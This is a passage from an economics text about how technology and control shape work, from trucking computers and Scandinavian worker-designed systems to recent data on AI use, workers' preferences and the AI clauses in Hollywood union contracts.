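Technology can also change who owns a firm's equipment, as Pagano and Rowthorn's theory predicts. American trucking is one of the clearest cases. Many long-distance drivers owned their trucks and carried loads for larger companies. Owning the truck gave them a reason to look after it, whereas a driver in a company truck could speed, take a longer break and leave the employer to pay for the extra fuel and wear.

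A driver who owned the truck, however, could look for better-paying loads elsewhere or threaten to leave to get more money. Suppose this costs the company 5 per trip, while careless driving in a company truck costs it 8. The company then does better if the driver owns the truck. If a computer that records stops and speed cuts the cost of careless driving to 2, the company does better to own the truck, provided the computer costs less than 3 per trip.

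Onboard computers that record how trucks are driven began to spread in the late 1980s. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) compared different parts of the US trucking industry between 1987 and 1992. Driver ownership fell more where more trucks got computers, particularly on long trips, where drivers had the most opportunity to speed and rest. Drivers of company trucks also drove more carefully when their trucks had computers. The computers removed one of the main advantages of letting drivers own their trucks, though they did not automate the driving.

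Companies took over trucks because they could now monitor the drivers, which would explain part of why company fleets used more monitoring than owner-drivers did after the change. Someone who looked only at the trucks afterwards might conclude instead that ownership had determined the technology. Software that cheaply checks freelancers' work could similarly make employers less dependent on self-employed people in other occupations.

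Earle, Pagano and Lesi (2002), in *Information Technology, Organizational Form, and Transition to the Market*, surveyed 330 firms in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia and found that ownership and organization affected the spread of computers more than the reverse. Communist planners had decided both who controlled these firms and what equipment they used, and rapid privatization then changed their ownership. This made it less likely that the new owners were simply a result of the firms' existing technology. The survey measured the share of employees who used personal computers or computer-controlled machines, so the results show how quickly firms adopted the technology, but not whether it made workers more capable or easier to replace.

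## Machines and software designed with workers

Worker directors and works councils can influence which machines a firm buys, but they usually have to choose from what suppliers already sell. In the 1970s and 1980s, unions and researchers in Scandinavia and Britain set out to design equipment that relied on workers' skills. Some of their designs worked, but very few stayed in use.

### The Norwegian metalworkers

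In 1970 the congress of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to oppose computer systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Local branches had been asking for help because employers were installing numerically controlled machines. The union applied for public research money and began a project in January 1971 under Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent the programming language Simula.

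A state research council funded the project. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that the committee handling the application met at the offices of the employers' association, which tried to move the project to an institute it trusted more. The union refused. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) describes the project as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers.

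The researchers first intended to study planning systems and write reports about them, but Nygaard feared that the reports would sit unread on shop stewards' shelves. In the autumn of 1971 the project redefined a "result" as any action by the union that gave members more influence over data processing at work. Workers at four plants then chose their own problems to investigate. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that their groups met for two or three hours at least twice a week. About 120 people helped produce the eight reports.

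*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) describes a factory where the way a new planning system worked would inevitably have led to more overtime. Its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look anything up, and operators could not program the new computer-controlled machines themselves. The project identified these faults but did not build a replacement.

It led instead to new rights. In 1974 the tire maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and the local union, with Nygaard's help, negotiated what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. A national agreement followed in April 1975. It required employers to tell union representatives about new systems before putting decisions into effect, to use language that nonspecialists could understand and to hand over the documentation. Workers could elect "data shop stewards"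 to handle these matters. A 1977 law then required Norwegian employers to let workers take part in designing the systems that planned and controlled their work, though management still made the final decision.

### The Örebro repair shop

The Swedish DEMOS project shows what workers could do with a temporary halt. In 1974 the state railway told the union at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that it would introduce a computer system called ISA-KLAR. The system would divide each repair into timed steps, such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Union representatives sat on management's project groups for two years. According to Ehn, the groups discussed technical details but never discussed who should plan the work.

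In 1976 the union began its own investigation with help from DEMOS researchers. It concluded that management should stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides had agreed on its design and use, and management accepted this. Two planning groups, in which repair workers did most of the designing, then proposed a different way of working, in which everyone would learn the whole job, from dismantling to final installation, and teams would plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor changes.

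The workers had designed a way to work without the software. A report on the following decade credited later progress at the shop to the union's ideas, its agreement on computer systems and a new managing director who largely shared its views on efficient organization. Ehn helped to run DEMOS and is not neutral, but this account credits much of the progress to management's change of mind.

### The Lucas plan

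Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, tried to change what their company produced. Lucas was cutting jobs, and in late 1974 the industry minister, Tony Benn, encouraged the stewards to draw up their own plan. They asked 180 outside experts and organizations for ideas but got almost no useful replies, so they sent a questionnaire to the workforce. Members developed the suggestions largely in their own time. In January 1976 the stewards published a plan with about 150 product ideas.

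Most were goods for customers, such as heat pumps and kidney machines, and would not have changed how Lucas employees worked. An exception was a group of "telechiric" devices, from the Greek for "distant hands". Industrial robots of the period repeated a fixed series of movements, whereas a telechiric device would reproduce a skilled person's hand movements somewhere else. A worker could, for example, use their own judgment to repair an underwater pipe while staying safely on the surface.

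Lucas rejected the plan within months. Management preferred to stay in its existing business and would not negotiate with the stewards' committee, which was not an official union body. The stewards got little practical help from national union leaders or the Labour government, according to Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott's *The Lucas Plan* (1982). Researchers at a London polytechnic later helped the stewards build a bus that could run on both roads and rails. The bus showed that at least one idea was technically feasible, but not that Lucas could have sold it at a profit.

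### UTOPIA and the newspaper page

By 1980 the Scandinavian researchers had concluded that good agreements were not enough, because a local union could choose only among the systems on the market. They and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore set out to create a new system for laying out newspaper pages. The project began in 1981 and was called UTOPIA, an acronym for training, technology and products seen from the perspective of quality of work.

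*Designing Democracy*, by the historian Lundin (2011), reports that most of the money came from the Swedish Center for Working Life, a government research institute, and from a state technology board. A tax on all employers' wage bills financed the institute. An earlier version of the paper (Lundin 2005) also lists the union and two universities as funders. About 15 people took part. According to *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, five were union members, who worked on the design alongside the researchers.

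The group started with diagrams of how information moved through a newspaper, which the graphic workers found too abstract. The work progressed once the researchers built imitation equipment, including wooden computer mice and a cardboard laser printer, and projected slides of possible screens. The workers could then act out making up a page and point out what was wrong. This let them contribute tacit knowledge they would have struggled to put in writing.

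Many newspapers were buying systems in which an assistant editor typed codes to position text and pictures, which took the job away from graphic workers. Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* adds that the graphic workers who remained could no longer use their expertise. The UTOPIA project specified tools that trained graphic workers would recognize from their craft and a screen that showed the page as it would print. This was technically ambitious, because neither laser printers nor such screens became widely known until about 1984.

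Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier, used the specification to develop a system called TIPS. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet used a pilot version of the image-processing part in production. Liber then ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company that was mainly interested in image processing. No finished version of the whole system reached the market, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) conclude in *User Participation* that newspapers never adopted it.

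On-screen page layout soon succeeded without union involvement. In 1985 the American company Aldus released PageMaker, which let anyone with a Macintosh arrange text and pictures on a page. The UTOPIA team had been right about the technology, but journalists could use such a screen as well as print workers could, so the union's claim to the work depended on agreements about who would do it.

UTOPIA also published its requirements in 1983, and unions used them in negotiations with employers. Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. TIPS can't be the reason, since it never went on sale. The published requirements may have helped, but so may Sweden's strong unions and labor laws. Scandinavian printers still lost many jobs. When the Danish newspaper Berlingske Tidende computerized,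 the union insisted on retraining for both the 200 workers who stayed and the 200 whom the paper dismissed.

The workers also disagreed about whose skills the system should protect. Journalists and graphic workers both claimed page layout. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that UTOPIA supported skilled craftsmen at the expense of the women who typed in journalists' copy. Two researchers had suggested that the new technology could let these typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but the agreements that UTOPIA endorsed reflect little of this idea. A tool that augments one group can therefore keep another out of better work, as the mule spinners' control over their assistants did.

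### The Manchester lathe

Howard Rosenbrock, a professor of control engineering in Manchester, thought engineers too often used computers to make skills unnecessary, when they could start from the skills people already had and help them develop as the technology changed. In the early 1980s he led a project, funded by a British public research council, to apply this principle to the design of a computer-controlled lathe, a machine that shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting tool. Engineers and social scientists made most of the decisions, so machinists had a less direct part in the design than the printers had in UTOPIA.

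The Manchester software was meant for the operator at the machine rather than a programmer in an office. The operator would choose the order of the cuts while the computer did the calculations. The operator would then make and correct the first part, and the lathe would repeat it. The design combined the shop-floor control of record-playback with the precision of numerical control.

Rosenbrock and his colleagues described the work in *Designing Human-Centred Technology* (1989), and a European research project extended the approach to other parts of the factory. The Manchester lathe did not become a standard commercial product, but the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak had already introduced a control in 1981 that let operators program a lathe by answering questions on its screen. Small workshops without a programming office had good reason to buy such machines. Manufacturers could therefore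 return programming to the shop floor without pressure from workers, as long as it suited their customers.

### Why so few designs survived

| Project | What people built or tested | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian metalworkers | No equipment | Management kept the final decision |
| Lucas plan | A few prototypes | Management refused to take part |
| UTOPIA | Pilot image system at a newspaper | Supplier ran out of capital |
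| Manchester lathe | Research system | No manufacturer adopted it as a standard product |

None of these projects ended because its central idea proved technically impossible, but a product has to be cheap and reliable in a way that a prototype doesn't. Ehn, who led UTOPIA, blames its failure on the limited resources of small Scandinavian countries. Doubts about how well TIPS would sell may also have contributed to Liber's difficulties, since the company that bought TIPS cared mainly about its image processing.

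Public funding for a design could disappear. According to Andersen, UTOPIA's researchers later planned to work with a technology company connected to the Greater London Enterprise Board, where the former Lucas steward Mike Cooley was a leading figure. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, which ended the plan.

A system for nurses in Norway did better on a smaller scale. The Florence project (1984–1987) developed it with hospital ward staff, who kept using it after the researchers had finished. Unlike TIPS, it did not need to win a market. But it was suited to particular wards, and it would have been more useful if it had exchanged information with the hospital's other computers.

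The largest success came from influencing buyers. TCO, the Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, set standards for computer screens and certified those that met them. Customers could look for the label, so manufacturers had a reason to comply. Bødker and colleagues report that by 2000, more than 100 million people were using certified equipment, and most didn't know that a union was behind it. But it is easier to set a standard for screens than for software that preserves skilled work, and safer screens don't stop employers from automating the jobs of the people who use them.

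### AI tools

The National Domestic Workers Alliance, which represents American nannies, cleaners and home care workers, has developed an AI tool called Ask Aya. The Alliance built its own technical staff and set up councils of workers to help decide what the tool should do and how to govern it. Ask Aya explains workers' legal rights, coaches them for conversations with employers and helps them write in several languages, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026).

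Ask Aya avoids TIPS's problem because workers can use it without an employer having to buy it. It may help them negotiate, but it doesn't replace the software that agencies use to assign shifts and monitor care. Cornell researchers found that many home care workers don't know their workplaces use AI. The Roosevelt Institute's article, written with help from the Alliance, gives no figures on how many people use Ask Aya or whether it has improved their pay or conditions.

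America's two largest teachers' unions have concentrated on training and on guides for judging companies' products. These guides resemble the TCO label, but they will affect what developers build only if schools follow them when they buy.

Empowerment Companion, the assistant for cleaners, is closer to an ordinary workplace tool. It turns work orders into prompts for each cleaner, and if a finished job doesn't meet the contract, it directs the cleaner back to what still needs doing. Acemoglu and colleagues don't mention cleaners helping to design it, and they report no measurements of its effects.

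The same features could make the assistant resemble Amazon's Flex app. If it records that a room took 14 minutes when the schedule allowed 10, it could suggest a better cleaning product, or the cleaner could use the record to ask for a more realistic schedule. A manager could also use the record to discipline the cleaner. The two tools may therefore differ more in purpose than in technology, as Acemoglu and colleagues suspect. They don't know which approach works better, or for whom, and can't predict which will prevail.

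The measured benefits they report, such as better reviews for couriers with hearing impairments, come from tools that companies or public agencies introduced. Engineers using Schneider Electric's assistant reportedly halved their average time on maintenance reports. To find out whether involving workers leads to better tools, researchers would need to compare tools for the same job designed with and without workers, and track pay, employment and monitoring as well as speed.

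### Designing without the power to buy

Giving workers a right to help design a tool can add options without changing which one the employer prefers. In the earlier example, the employer makes 30 with an AI assistant, after paying 5 for it, and 35 with a machine that replaces the worker. Even if a public grant made the assistant free, the employer would make 35 either way.

Workers' knowledge could change the employer's choice by making the assistant better. If their suggestions raised the value of the assisted task from 115 to 121, the employer would make 36 after paying for the assistant and would buy it. Workers' participation in design can therefore be enough to get the assistant chosen when the two options are already close in profit.

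When they are further apart, design rights and a veto work best together. Suppose the assistant is worth 115 and workers can refuse the machine. The employer then buys the assistant, because it brings in 30 and the worker without it brings in only 20. If workers have a veto but no assistant is on the market, the worker keeps the old job unchanged, and if the assistant is available but workers have no veto, the employer buys the machine.

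Bjerknes and Bratteteig similarly write of the Scandinavian projects that if an organization is unwilling to introduce what its workers have designed, the process becomes "a nice experiment for those who participated". Bødker and colleagues observed that although Swedish unions had grown weaker by the 1990s, production changed in the direction the unions had wanted a decade earlier, because top managers now supported it.

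Workers who get the tool they designed also need some control over how their employer uses it. The Norwegian data agreements at least required employers to explain a system to the people who worked with it and show them its documentation. To stop an employer from using the cleaners' assistant to set faster schedules, the cleaners would need an agreement limiting what managers could do with its records.

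## How AI is used when workers or employers choose it

The graphic workers on the UTOPIA project could not use their page-layout system unless a newspaper bought it. Today an employee can open a general-purpose chatbot on a phone and decide which parts of a job to give it, while the employer builds AI into the company's software. These two kinds of use differ, as we would expect if control affects how people use AI, but much of the difference may have other causes.

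### Individual chats and business software

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, tracks how people use Anthropic's Claude models. An automated system samples conversations and sorts them into five types, which Anthropic groups under automation or augmentation.

Two of the types count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and adds little or nothing afterward. In a feedback loop, the user might ask Claude to edit an email and then ask for a more casual version. The other three types count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude develop a piece of work together. In validation, the user asks Claude to check something, and in learning, the user asks for an explanation. Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both can involve several rounds of changes.

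On Claude.ai, where individuals chat with the model, the balance has moved back and forth, according to Anthropic's January 2026 edition.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | About 47% | About 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

By February 2026 the augmentation share was 53 percent, as PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports.

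Businesses and software developers often use Claude through a programming interface, which lets their own programs send it requests automatically. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of this use as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. This share had fallen sharply by February 2026. However, the earlier and later shares may not be quite comparable, because much of the traffic had come to be from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which breaks one job into many small requests. Requests through the interface were still far more likely to be directive than chats.

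### Other explanations for the gap

Individuals and businesses use Claude for different tasks. Chat users ask for more help with writing and education, while the programming interface handles more coding and office administration. This difference could explain the whole gap in automation. Suppose both groups automate 80 percent of coding and office tasks and 40 percent of writing and education tasks. If coding and office tasks make up a quarter of individuals' use and nine-tenths of businesses' use, the automation share is 50 percent for individuals and 76 percent for businesses.

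The interface also affects how much use is counted as directive. A company's program might ask Claude to draft a reply to every customer complaint, and an employee might then rewrite each draft before sending it. The request would look directive because the rewriting happens elsewhere. Chatbot users and programming-interface users also don't correspond neatly to workers and employers, because independent developers use the programming interface and managers use the chatbot. In February 2026, 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and another 12 percent were coursework, so fewer than half were for work.

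Anthropic (2026) compared two of its own products, ordinary Claude conversations and Claude Code, by rating from 1 to 5 how many decisions users left to Claude. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two-thirds of that difference came from users leaving more decisions to Claude on the same tasks. The typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session that did so took one prompt. A gap remained when both products ran on the same model. These results suggest that people hand over whole tasks when the interface makes it easy, though those who choose Claude Code may already have wanted to delegate.

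Workers can also delegate tasks to AI and keep their jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and spent part of their time building tools to keep track of the agents. But junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, so people trying to enter the field may have found fewer openings.

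OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable records, though neither company separates workers' choices from employers'. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues classified messages from people on individual plans. About 49 percent of the messages were requests for information or advice, 40 percent were requests for ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 percent were neither. Among messages about work, 56 percent were requests to produce something. Such requests are not the same as automation, since a draft can be one step in a long collaboration.

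In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft examined 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and recorded separately what the user wanted to do and what the AI did. For example, when a user asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment and the AI's is teaching. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap at all. What the AI did can therefore be a poor guide to which human task, if any, it has taken over.

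### What workers want to hand over

Records of use can't show what workers would choose if they had better tools or more say. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers directly between January and May 2025. The researchers took tasks from a US government database of occupations and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. The final dataset covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations, rated by 1,500 US workers who did the work themselves.

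Each worker first talked about their job and their views on AI. For every familiar task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing work, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do all of it for them. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how well current systems could do the tasks.

Workers leaned toward automation for 46 percent of the tasks, giving them an average rating above 3. Few averages were near either end of the scale, with 7 percent of tasks at 4 or more and 6 percent at 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 percent of favorable or neutral responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers leaned toward automating only 17 percent of tasks. One worker in the field wanted help with tedious workflow but "no content creation."

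These answers suggest that workers in control would not simply refuse automation. Many want less drudgery, as did the railway repairers in Örebro. But the survey question doesn't specify what happens to the time saved. An accountant who hands over eight hours of data entry might go home early, take on more interesting work, or do eight more hours of data entry for other clients. A self-employed accountant can choose among these, while an employed one has to guess what the employer will do.

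Shao and colleagues also asked how much the worker and the AI would need to collaborate for a task to go well, on a scale from no human involvement to constant human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 percent of tasks. Shao and colleagues treat this as a measure of what workers want, but they asked what the task would need, so the answers may partly reflect doubt about the technology. Among workers who voiced concerns about AI, 45 percent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23 percent feared that it would replace them.

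### What developers build

Shao and colleagues divided the tasks into four zones according to whether workers wanted automation and whether AI could provide it. They then used a language model to match the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large Silicon Valley investor. About 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers were less keen to automate.

The average task attracted about as many start-ups in each zone, so investors appear to have paid little attention to workers' wishes rather than working against them. Start-ups clustered around software development and business analysis, perhaps because customers there have money and founders know the work. Academic papers on AI agents matched workers' wishes somewhat better, although they too concentrated on computing and engineering.

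The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of Claude conversations in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, so this low share could overstate how badly AI serves them. The experts' ratings are also well out of date, because they predate most of the rise in AI agents' scores on freelance projects.

Later surveys asked about hopes and expectations for AI rather than particular tasks. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. More than half described meaningful work done with AI, careers that still mattered or new kinds of jobs when asked what they hoped an economy with AI would look like in ten years. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their work, and about a third hoped for widely shared gains.

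Respondents who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. They may be enthusiasts, or hold positions that let them keep the benefits. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, computer and mathematical workers about 30 percent, and women only 12 percent.

American workers as a whole are more pessimistic. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) presents a survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 51 percent thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, and 6 percent thought most would go to workers. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. Groundwork is a progressive advocacy group, but its findings are compatible with Anthropic's, since people can hope for one outcome and expect another.

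### Bringing AI to work

Workers most clearly choose AI for themselves when they use personal chatbot accounts on the job. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 *Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries who mostly worked at desks, 78 percent of AI users said they brought their own AI tools to work. The following year, *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported regular use of personal AI tools at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed, although only 40 percent had bought an official subscription. A company could count toward the 90 percent with only a few regular users. Both surveys are probably too old to describe current use, because many employers have since bought AI tools for their staff.

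A worker with a personal AI account controls the tool but not the employer's information. In 2023, Samsung banned chatbots from company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. An employer can also supply an approved tool, which protects the information but may let managers see how workers use the tool.

What workers do with the time they save depends partly on whether their employer knows about it. Suppose AI lets a worker finish 40 hours' work in 30. A worker who keeps quiet and takes the ten hours off earns a third more per hour worked. But if the employer finds out and fills the ten hours with similar work, output rises by a third for the same pay. The worker therefore has a reason to hide a useful method, just as workers in Cullen and colleagues' model have a reason to hide their know-how.

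Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent saved eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Widespread use may make the savings harder to hide, or demanding employers may push more people to use AI.

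Two smaller studies come from companies that sell workplace software. Hubstaff, which makes time-tracking tools, commissioned a poll of 1,068 people in computer-based jobs. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46 percent of AI users in the poll said their employers expected them to handle more after they started using AI. About a quarter put the time they saved into extra work. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (2026) describes Zoom research suggesting that workers keep some of the saved time, about 30 minutes a day, for errands and exercise.

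### Tools from below and orders from above

Interviews inside companies better show what happens when workers start an AI project and when managers do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft paper, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so their counts don't represent the whole economy. A Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes many of the study's cases.

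Some employees used AI to build tools for their own work. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates and only learned from Claude that it was written in Python. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. Of about 100 AI-built programs that researchers could classify, 80 percent automated tasks people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, according to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026).

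Managers' projects more often met resistance. At one company, an expert whose help was needed on an AI project compared cooperating to building their own coffin. Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten, and management considered giving gift cards to speed them up.

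Workers also guarded methods they had developed themselves. Mark, a law firm assistant, wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did. When two partners asked him how, he refused to share what he called his secret recipe. Elsewhere, an executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved because they wanted to spend ten free hours a week walking their dogs. In these cases, workers who had control over AI willingly automated part of their work and used that control to keep the benefits for themselves.

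Employers received most of the gains interviewees identified. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. Only 1 percent gave employees more rest. These figures count uses regardless of their size, and they probably miss some of the time workers hid. They also come from companies' existing workplaces, so they can't show how the same employees would have divided the gains if they had been in charge.

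Few of the companies had laid people off. Two had eliminated jobs because of automation, and five had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI. But two-thirds said they were hiring less. An employee who automates their own task can therefore keep the job and gain some free time, while the employer drops plans to hire someone else.

### Freelancers

Freelancers usually own their computers, choose their software and keep whatever time they save. If owning the tools were enough to protect workers, freelancers should do better than employees.

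A freelance translator who charges $600 for a 12-hour job earns $50 an hour. If AI cuts the job to four hours and the price stays at $600, the translator earns $150 an hour, a gain that a translator on a fixed salary wouldn't receive. But competitors can use the same AI. If they drive the price down to $200, the translator is back to $50 an hour and needs three times as many jobs to earn as much as before. The client may also use AI directly and pay an employee $80 to check the result, leaving the freelancer with nothing.

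Early studies of freelance websites found losses of this kind. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, freelancers in writing-related work saw their monthly jobs fall by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. A record of high-quality work did not protect them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu estimated that new postings for writing, coding and similar jobs fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work within eight months of the release.

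Both estimates are for AI that was far less capable than today's. Current AI can complete about two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to an acceptable standard. The estimates also measure work on particular websites, and some clients may have moved elsewhere. Freelancers who used AI to take on larger projects could have gained even as the number of postings fell.

In a more recent Anthropic survey of Claude users, 27 percent said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Some of those services would presumably have come from freelancers, so AI can assist one worker while replacing another.

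Nine of the 58 companies interviewed had cut outside contracts for software, customer service or legal work. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas contractors, and an executive who had dropped a foreign design firm said AI was faster, better and cheaper. More of the companies cut outside contracts than cut employees' jobs through automation. This may be mainly because a company can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss staff. Many of the contractors probably worked for outsourcing firms and owned no more of their tools than the clients' employees did.

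## Union agreements and licences on AI

Freelancers choose their own AI tools but can't stop clients or competitors from using the same ones. Film writers, actors and dockers own none of the technology, but their unions have won some say over how employers use it and what employers pay when they do.

### Screenwriters and AI drafts

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text not count as source material, and that companies not train AI on members' work. The guild won its demand on source material, but the contract handles the other two differently.

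Companies may still produce a script with AI and hire a writer to improve it. Without further rules, they could save money by paying the writer for a rewrite instead of a new screenplay. Article 72 of the contract (Writers Guild of America, 2023) removes that saving by requiring the company to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay written from scratch. The company must also tell the writer that the draft came from AI, and the draft can't reduce the writer's credit. If the company then gives the improved script to a second writer, it can pay that person the ordinary rewrite rate.

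A company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, and a writer needs the company's consent to use one. The company can still require software that doesn't generate text, such as a plagiarism checker.

Article 72 protects the pay for a writer's work better than it protects the number of jobs. It does not require a company to hire a writer, and a writer who uses AI with permission may finish sooner and leave less work for others. The contract's staffing rules protect jobs more directly. On many pay-television and streaming series, the company must keep two writers besides the head writer during filming, usually for at least 20 weeks, even if AI could handle the revisions.

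The guild made less progress on the use of scripts to train AI. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so they can license them to AI companies. The 2023 contract did not settle whether such training infringes rights the writers have kept, but it reserved their right to argue that it does. The 2026 contract (Writers Guild of America, 2026) also requires studios to notify the guild when they sell a license to train a public, commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any."

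That gives writers information but no right to refuse and no set price. The duty also doesn't apply if a studio trains its own model or grants a free license, or if an AI company takes the scripts without permission.

Writers Guild of America members approved the 2026 contract on April 24 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then there were fewer jobs for it to cover. The guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) attributes the decline to a contraction of the industry, which also strained the union's health fund, and doesn't mention AI as a cause. The decline is therefore weak evidence of whether Article 72 worked, because a studio that makes fewer shows needs fewer writers with or without AI.

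### How an actor licenses a digital replica

AI can copy an actor's voice or likeness as well as their work. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates terms for these copies, which are called digital replicas. Its *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a producer makes in connection with an actor's job on a production from existing replicas, which a producer might license from the actor.

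The process starts with the performer's consent, which must be "clear and conspicuous" under SAG-AFTRA's 2024 code for network television. The performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the employment contract. This requirement addresses cases like one Ajunwa (2025) recounts in *AI and Captured Capital*, in which a background actor reported to a trailer after a few days of filming and posed for a bank of cameras without learning whether or how the producers would use the resulting copy. Other background actors said they had felt unable to refuse.

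The 2026 film and television agreement strengthens this step a little. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must have a business reason for requesting a scan, though it doesn't have to volunteer the reason. The same protections apply if the producer builds the replica from ordinary footage instead of a scan.

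Producers may use a replica to alter a performance without getting new consent, as long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded." That wording left room for a producer to change the script afterward and claim that the actor had agreed to the new version. Under the 2026 terms, a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of performing the scene. If an actor films a scene in which her character forgives her brother, and the producer later wants the character to threaten him, the producer needs new consent. Producers will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, but only for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027.

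Under the commercials contract, performers earn the same when a replica is used in their place as when they appear in person, including the fees for each period the commercial runs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In film and television, pay for using an existing replica used to be negotiable. The 2026 agreement sets a minimum of an actor's day rate and adds residuals, which are payments for repeat showings, wherever a human performance would have earned them.

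Actors have the least power over withdrawing consent. The talent agents' summary lists no general right to cancel consent once given. It does include a collective form of withdrawal. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without this rule, replicas could weaken actors' strikes as automated equipment weakened the New York printers' strike in 1974. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for its use unless the union approves the buyer, who must accept the same obligations.

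### Licensing a voice

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements with companies that sell AI voices. Its January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios covered voices for video games. Performers had to consent to the use of their replicas and could opt out of new projects, a clearer right of withdrawal than film actors have. Under an August 2024 agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertising, performers could set their own price at or above the union minimum and approve or refuse each advertisement.

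In the Ethovox agreement of October 2024, the company planned to train a general voice model on many actors' recordings. The actors would receive a fee for the recording session and a share of revenue for as long as the model was in use. This is closer to worker-licensed AI than anything in the film contracts, because the actors share in the revenue from a model that doesn't reproduce any one actor's voice.

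These terms set what a performer can refuse or charge, but a minimum price doesn't help a performer whose voice no advertiser chooses. A replica can also take work from other actors, even when the owner of the voice has consented. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced an AI version of Darth Vader that used the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Other actors had voiced the character in games, and SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with US labor regulators, arguing that the company behind the game had replaced union members' work without bargaining.

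### Performers who do not exist

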